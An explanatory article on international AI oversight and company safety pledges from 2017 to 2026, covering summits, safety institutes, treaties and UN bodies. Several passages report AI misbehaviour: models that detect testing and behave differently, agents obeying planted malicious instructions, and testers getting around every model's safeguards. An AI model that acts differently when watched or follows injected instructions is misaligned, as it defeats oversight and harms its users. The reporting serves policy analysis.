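# International AI oversight and AI companies' safety commitments from the late 2010s to 2026

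## What kinds of AI oversight exist, and what had been promised before 2023?

AI oversight is the rules, promises and checks that governments, international bodies and AI companies use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In the late 2010s it consisted almost entirely of lists of ethical principles. Since then, governments have issued joint declarations and passed laws with fines attached, and companies have written their own safety policies. Observers disagree about whether these measures give anyone more control over the technology than they had in 2018.

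Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that counted in 2023 may not count now, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they have mostly based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations pose extra risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier developers starts at 10^26. Few organisations can pay for training on that scale. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

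### Whom the rules bind

The instruments of oversight fall into four rough types.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | Nobody in law; supporters put their names to a set of values | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Voluntary commitment | The company or state that made the promise | Damage to reputation, perhaps the loss of staff or customers; no legal penalty |
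| National law | Everyone within its scope, often including foreign firms that sell in the country | Fines, orders or lawsuits, provided an authority acts |
| Treaty | States that ratify it; companies only once a state passes a law to carry it out | Protest, dispute procedures or retaliation by other states |

One type of oversight can turn into another. A company's own policy acquires legal force when a legislature penalizes breaking it, as California did in 2025 with SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, points out that OpenAI now risks penalties if it fails to follow the framework it published to comply with that law. A state can also write a company's old promise into a legal agreement, as California's attorney general did with the OpenAI Charter of 2018. Conversely, a law whose regulator has no staff, or whose start date is repeatedly postponed, constrains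 companies about as much as a list of principles does.

### Four tests of direction

Oversight can grow in coverage, strictness, enforcement or effect on behaviour. Coverage is the number of companies and countries that a rule or promise applies to. Strictness is how much it requires of them, and whether the requirement is precise enough for an outsider to tell when someone has failed to meet it. Enforcement is whether anyone checks compliance, and whether anyone has been penalised for a breach. Effect on behaviour is whether companies act differently because of the rule or promise.

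Behaviour matters most and is the hardest to measure, since nobody can observe what a company would have done without the rule. The best evidence comes from cases where a company kept a promise to its own disadvantage, such as by delaying a release or losing a contract. A company that was already testing its models shows very little by keeping a promise to test them.

Suppose three companies have promised to withhold any model that fails an outside safety test, and a regulator can fine them if they release one. Twenty companies then sign a new agreement that replaces the old one, but it commits them only to "take testing into account" and gives no regulator a role. Coverage has grown from three companies to twenty, which news reports would probably lead with, but strictness and enforcement have both fallen. If the original three start releasing models that failed the test, behaviour has got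 worse as well.

### The first principles, 2017 to 2021

By the end of 2022, companies, governments and scientists had produced many texts on AI oversight, but hardly any gave anyone the power to compel compliance. The European Commission had proposed a binding AI law in April 2021, which was still a draft.

One of the earliest texts with wide support among AI researchers was a list of 23 principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Some covered familiar topics such as privacy. Others dealt with issues that governments would not take up for several years, stating that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that systems able to improve or copy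 themselves should be subject to strict control measures. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both signed. Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories followed the principles, and the text does not explain what strict control measures would be. California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles in August 2018, but the resolution created no duties for anyone.

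Governments adopted their own AI principles in May 2019 through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Its recommendation on AI has five principles for AI systems, covering inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability, along with five pieces of advice on national policy. All 36 members at the time and six other countries adhered to it. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but members expect one another to try to follow them, and the organisation reports on their progress. The OECD tightened the text somewhat in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The recommendation's largest practical effect has probably been on vocabulary, since the EU used much of the OECD's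 definition of an AI system in its own law.

In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Some of the governments that adopted it run extensive surveillance programmes. UNESCO can ask them for periodic reports and help them assess their readiness to apply the recommendation, but it cannot make them end those programmes. The United States, home to the most frontier developers, was not a member at the time. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023, and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

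Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, then at ETH Zurich, measured how far such texts agreed. For their 2019 review, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, they collected 84 documents from companies, public bodies, professional associations and others, and recorded which ethical values each one mentioned. No value appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47, while solidarity appeared in only six.

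The guidelines named similar values but differed on how to interpret each one, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. For example, some placed responsibility with developers and designers, others with institutions or the whole industry, and they disagreed over whether an AI system itself might be accountable in the way a person is. A company cannot breach a demand for responsibility that doesn't specify who is responsible. The guidelines were vague partly because a text can attract dozens of governments more easily if it commits them to little. None of the guidelines reviewed came from an African or South American country acting independently of an international body.

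### Google's weapons pledge

Two companies made more specific promises in 2018. What later happened to those promises is the best evidence from the period of how much a voluntary commitment is worth.

Google made its promise under pressure from its own staff. The company had been working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google decided not to renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles, which he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", a line highlighted at the time by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Pichai did not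 specify how anyone would hold Google to these standards, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* made clear.

The principles began with seven aims, among them being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, that could have come from almost any of the 84 guidelines. The part with an edge was a separate list of applications that Google would not design or deploy, which Google still had on its website in April 2024. It had four entries:

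- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's list was stricter than anything in the OECD text, but it had gaps. Google could still go ahead with a harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons entry defined what it banned by "principal purpose", which left room for software that helps an army without directly injuring anyone, and Pichai said Google would keep working with the military on noncombat projects. The list also ended with a warning that it might evolve.

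On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the seven aims and four exclusions in its AI principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika presented the change in a post titled *Responsible AI*. The new principles no longer mentioned weapons or surveillance. They still called for weighing benefits against risks, but Google now undertook to "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, whereas it had previously ruled out work that contravened them.

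Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had become a general-purpose technology, and the G7, standards bodies and individual democracies had by then published frameworks to draw on. They were thus citing the spread of outside frameworks as a reason to loosen Google's own promise. The second was the global competition for leadership in AI. They thought that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together, including on national security. Politics may have mattered more than either reason. The change came just weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, as the AFP report in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out. But the same post also announced an expanded version of Google's safety framework for frontier models.

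EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) called this a broken promise. Strictly speaking, Google withdrew the promise, since it had warned that the list might change and then changed it publicly. The difference means little to anyone who relied on the pledge, but a count of broken promises would not include this case. DeepMind and its founders had also signed a pledge in July 2018, organised by the Future of Life Institute, to take no part in lethal autonomous weapons. Google cannot change the text of that pledge, which is also unenforceable.

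On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether this work would have breached the 2018 list. A general-purpose model is not a weapon whose principal purpose is injury, even when an army uses it. Alex Turner, one of the researchers who fought the deal from inside the company, recalls Hassabis insisting that its principles "haven't changed" (Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). That is a fair description only of the text since February 2025, which differs from the 2018 version. Google's own responsibility report (2026) describes its work as guided by the principles "which we updated last year".

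Staff objected again, as they had in 2018 over Maven, when their protest helped end the contract. This time Google signed despite the opposition. A Google director left in June (Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*), and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in the autumn over the company's military contracts (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Competition may explain part of the difference from 2018. Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show the Pentagon working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as well as Google (Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*), so a company that refuses can expect a rival to take the work. Only employees had ever enforced the 2018 pledge, and by 2026 they could no longer cite its text and had lost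 much of their leverage.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In April 2018 it published a Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would turn into a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

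This is an early if-then commitment, a promise that a stated event will bring a stated response, and it is more exact than anything in the Asilomar or OECD principles. It would still be hard to tell when the event had happened, because OpenAI named no outside judge of whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to AGI. The two-year figure is only an illustration, and OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead, so a company that believes it is in the lead never has to act on it.

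The Charter gained some legal standing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions for not opposing the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) uses slightly stronger wording, listing the company's use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the state secured. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's structure before and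 after the change and counted the stop-and-assist promise among those that had survived.

It is doubtful how much protection this gives. The California clause requires OpenAI to publish the Charter but only describes how the company will use it. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in its mission, but the list of changes that need such notice does not include changes to the Charter's text. A judge would also have to decide what "value-aligned" means before ordering OpenAI to help a competitor, and it is hard to imagine a judge issuing such an order.

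OpenAI did better on a more exact clause in the same memorandum, which set a number and a deadline, so anyone could check whether it was met. The clause gave OpenAI a year to seat a second director who serves on the non-profit's board but not on the company's. OpenAI met this requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to a critical review called *OpenAI Report Card*. The reviewers considered this the bare minimum.

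Critics also cite OpenAI's mission statement as evidence of a retreat from safety. Gioino (2026) reported in February 2026 that the company had removed all safety language from the statement when it restructured, leaving only the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter is almost the same and also lacks the word "safely". The two attorneys general also obtained a rule that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

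The changes of spring 2026 are harder to explain away. On 26 April, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document omits the Charter's promise to stop competing, as Euronews (2026) noted the next day. The closest it comes is that Altman expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the old promise in one respect, because it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But it has no trigger, and Altman writes "we expect" where the Charter had "we commit". He also promises transparency about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not mention the Charter.

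In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work. The Charter was still on its website three weeks later, but OpenAI had not said whether it still applied. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to state, in the first annual report required by the restructuring, whether it still stands by stop-and-assist and what it has done to prepare for it. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested other ways to address the danger at the end of a race in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would restrain both OpenAI and its rivals.

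## What have the international AI summits agreed since 2023?

Since November 2023, governments have held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits produced four declarations, a network of government bodies that test AI models, and a regular scientific report on AI risk, but no binding rules. A promise that dozens of governments make together ought to be harder to drop than Google's weapons pledge, which the company could withdraw at any time because no other party had agreed to it.

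### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration along with the EU, and New Zealand joined a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also named problems of control, in which a model does not do what people intend.

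The commitments were much weaker than the warning, and a government could do nothing without breaching them. Signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ by country. They also encouraged developers to be open, to the extent appropriate in context, about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments accepted that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models. The agreement was more practical than the declaration, and a new British body would do the testing.

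South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), again without China. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", so the agenda had already begun to widen. But they also backed creating more government testing bodies, and companies made their own safety pledges alongside the declaration.

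A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made the most specific government promise of the summit series. They agreed to define when a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples included a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. They planned to advance this work before the next summit, in France. Outsiders could have held governments and companies to an agreed threshold.

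### Paris, and the two refusals

France deliberately dropped "safety" from the title of its meeting, the AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, by a member of the summit's steering committee, says France chose to move away from the earlier focus on safety towards open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion.

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Their priorities included access to AI, the future of work, energy use and avoiding market concentration. On safety, they commended the first two summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement does not mention severe risks or the thresholds that ministers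 had promised in Seoul, though nobody announced that this work had stopped.

France and its partners founded Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion across the EU. A coalition on AI's environmental effects started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

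The United States and Britain refused to sign. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Washington gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance had told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. By contrast, a British government spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

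The British explanation is hard to take at face value, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and never mentions national security. The obvious difference is that the United States, which had not endorsed the earlier declaration, endorsed this one.

### New Delhi

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was by far the largest. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* reports more than 250,000 registered attendees and 400 official sessions, whereas the Bletchley Park meeting was small and invitation-only. The summit's declaration also had the most endorsers so far. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and a later Indian count reached 91 countries and organisations. The endorsers include the United States, China,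 Russia and Iran.

They could all endorse it because it doesn't require them to do anything. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In the part on security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Before the summit, an Indian organiser had insisted that the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", as Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* reported. Brazil and Japan led a working group on the subject, and the commons was one of its two planned products. The commons may help countries with no testing capacity of their own, but it doesn't commit anyone to test a model.

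Companies also promised less than they had in Seoul. They committed to sharing anonymised information about how people use AI and to improving testing in more languages, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, openly rejected global governance of AI, and his government could still endorse the declaration without contradicting that position.

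### Did the agenda move away from severe risks?

Critics of the summits claim that governments shifted their focus from severe risks to investment and access. One way to check is to count words in the four summit declarations. The counts below cover the body of each leaders' or participants' declaration and include compounds such as "risk-based".

| Declaration | Countries behind it | Uses of "risk" | Uses of "frontier" | What governments undertook on safety |
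| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28, plus the EU | 18 | 8 | To study frontier risks together and develop national policies |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10, plus the EU | 4 | 2 | To support testing bodies and cooperation between them |
| Paris, 2025 | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 0 | To keep addressing risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87, plus the EU and a UN fund | 0 | 0 | None; they recognised voluntary tools and measures |

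The Bletchley declaration is the longest text, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. Counting words is a crude method, since a declaration can mention risk often without binding anyone. But here a closer reading supports the same conclusion, and IAPS also found that the New Delhi text omits the frontier risks that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

The claim is somewhat overstated. Access was on the agenda from the start, as the Bletchley Declaration discussed the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity. The early texts created no duties, so nobody lost legal protection when they disappeared. The main loss was the unfinished work, especially on the thresholds.

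Defenders of the later summits reply that wider participation was itself progress. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) welcomed a larger and more diverse circle of participants and a discussion of governance closer to real conditions. The number of African countries endorsing the summit text rose from three at Bletchley Park to twelve in New Delhi. People in those countries will live with the effects of AI whether or not anyone builds a frontier model there, and their governments have little reason to accept rules that ten rich countries wrote without them. For many of these countries, lack of access to AI is also a more immediate problem than a rogue model.

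This is a good argument for inviting more countries, but a weaker one for accepting a text that demands as little as New Delhi's. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) credit New Delhi with a less Western agenda, but also report complaints that corporations had captured the event and that civil society groups were physically shut out.

Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, propose two tracks for the summits, so that public engagement can expand without pushing out sustained work on frontier AI. They trace much of the series' trouble to how governments run it. Each host sets its own agenda, and only an improvised secretariat carries work from one year to the next. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* adds that nobody tracks whether governments deliver what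 they promised at the previous summit. That would explain how the Seoul thresholds could disappear without anyone having to account for them.

### The AI safety institutes

The testing session at Bletchley Park had more lasting results than the declaration. Britain used the session to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own institute at the same summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in an international network, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Kenya and the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, except Germany and Italy, which took part through the EU.

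The British and American institutes and the international network all changed names in 2025. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with people who, he said, had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By the end of the year the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

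Government safety testing largely continued despite the name changes. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its staff found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though the effort required was rising. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to extract forbidden biological information rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute also kept studying whether models could escape human control.

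CAISI kept its agreements with American developers and its interest in cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it also took on the more competitive task of assessing foreign systems. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that software agents built on these models were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. This is a real safety finding, but it also suits a government trying to sell American AI abroad, and CAISI's tests of American models deserve at least as much publicity.

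The institutes are probably the summits' most useful result, but at the end of 2025 neither had the legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. They depended on companies to volunteer models for testing and to keep providing access.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific assessment of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well anyone can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Bengio and an independent team of writers decide on the content, with support from a secretariat at the British institute. Because the assessment summarises published research and makes no policy recommendations, governments that disagree about regulation can more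 easily back it.

An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed in January 2025. It concluded that developers had become better at training models to behave safely, but that no existing method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. It also described a dilemma for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait, a risk may arrive before they are prepared for it.

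The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that safeguards had improved and were harder to get around, though attackers still often succeeded. It recommended no particular law but described the value of layering several imperfect protections, so that one can catch what another misses. It also reported that some models had become able to tell when they were being tested and to behave differently, which made tests before release a less reliable guide to behaviour afterwards. Twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of developers' risk management remained voluntary.

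Governments showed little sign of acting on either edition at the summits it was meant to inform. The first appeared 12 days before the Paris meeting and the second 16 days before the New Delhi declaration, and neither summit's declaration mentions the report. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second. The report's clearest connection to a rule is in the EU, where Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice for general-purpose models. His role shows that the same expertise reached lawmakers, but not that the report changed their minds.

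### The rival meetings of summer 2026

Between June and September 2026, governments discussed AI at several large meetings outside the summit series. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, treats these meetings as evidence that the two leading AI powers are diverging.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined President Trump and the other leaders to discuss AI, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). Some of the language missing from New Delhi returned. The G7 Research Group reports that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information because of recent developments in frontier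 models. So governments were still interested in dangerous capabilities, but had become more willing to discuss them among allies than in front of ninety delegations.

A month later China gathered a different set of countries in Shanghai, where 29 of them signed an agreement on 16 July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a permanent intergovernmental body based in the city. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. On 17 July President Xi Jinping opened China's annual AI conference in person for the first time, offering a package of aid to developing countries and praising the opportunities of open-source AI. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) describes this as a bid to make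 Beijing an alternative rule-setter. Fudan University (2026) reported that seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement on 31 July.

The Shanghai agreement establishes a standing organisation by treaty, which none of the four summits did. It is unclear how much the organisation will do for safety. China describes its purpose as international cooperation and global governance, and Xi's offers, like the agenda in New Delhi, were mostly about access and development. A permanent secretariat could in time support common testing or accident reporting, but it could equally help spread Chinese technology, as the American delegation in New Delhi had hoped to spread American technology.

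The divide is real, but countries do not fall neatly into two camps. Brazil, Indonesia and Serbia joined the Chinese organisation after endorsing the New Delhi declaration alongside the United States. More than 170 countries sent representatives to a UN dialogue on AI in Geneva in July. On 2 September innovation ministers of the G20, which the United States chaired that year, issued a joint statement in favour of policies that promote innovation. The Washington Examiner's commentary *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the statement as the American answer to Shanghai, which is odd because China also agreed to it. The United States and China seem to agree most easily about growth. They were also moving ahead with a formal dialogue on AI by November.

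Switzerland will host the next summit in the original series, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are safe use and prosperity. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political results. That promise follows complaints about corporate capture at the New Delhi summit.

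## Is a binding international agreement on AI any closer?

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how companies build or release frontier models. Governments have written one binding treaty on AI in general, but it has not taken effect. Diplomacy in autumn 2026 produced a mandate for more talks on autonomous weapons, a promised line of communication between Washington and Beijing, and a Canadian proposal for a global safety board.

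### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

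A country that joins must assess the risks that AI systems pose to those values and take steps to reduce them. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to complain and to get enough information to challenge a decision. Governments must also consider whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though the convention bans nothing. It has no capability thresholds, fines or inspectors. Members report on their progress to a conference of the parties, starting within two years of joining. The main penalty for falling short is criticism from other governments.

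The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each country can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists declarations with widely differing choices. Norway will apply the duties to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so a company that already complies with that law should notice little change.

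The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all, so it would not affect the Pentagon's agreements with Google and other AI companies. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, and a laboratory could probably argue that this exemption covers a powerful model it has not released.

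Albania became the convention's 21st signatory in June 2026. Signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four still needed must come from member countries. Fifteen members have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if that came in December 2026, it would not be in force before April 2027.

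The United States looks unlikely to ratify the convention. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration, which openly rejects global governance of AI, would have to ask the Senate to approve it by a two-thirds vote.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025, but neither can impose binding rules. The resolution that created them, 79/325, carried out a commitment from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on technology policy, as Brookings explains.

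The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Their job is to summarise research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, scientists and campaigners. The panel and the dialogue both deal only with civilian AI.

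The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. The panel released a preliminary report there. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children and the erosion of democratic institutions. At the meeting, UN secretary-general António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build their skills and an initiative on environmental transparency.

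Hickok and colleagues, whose organisation had lobbied for a panel of this kind, are generous in calling the two bodies "concrete governance architecture". The General Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a matter like this, so it could not give either body binding power. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its decisions.

A scientific panel can still lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed a climate convention two years later. The United States ratified that convention within months, but in 2026 it voted against even appointing the AI panel.

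### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments came closer to negotiating binding rules on weapons than on any other use of AI. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) concerned systems that can select and attack targets without a human decision. The treaty has 128 parties and restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a new protocol.

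In October, 50 states including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil called for a strict mandate on autonomous weapons, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). They proposed an expert group that would meet for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year. By the time of the conference, more than 100 states were pushing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which also cites the Guardian. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

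Russia, the United States and Israel were among the opponents. Washington largely prefers each state to impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. Under the CCW's consensus rule, one determined opponent is enough. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) records how the wording changed over the week:

| When | What the draft would have had states do |
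| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

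Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the same outcome. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. AFP's headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was more favourable than the Guardian's description of the same night as a collapse.

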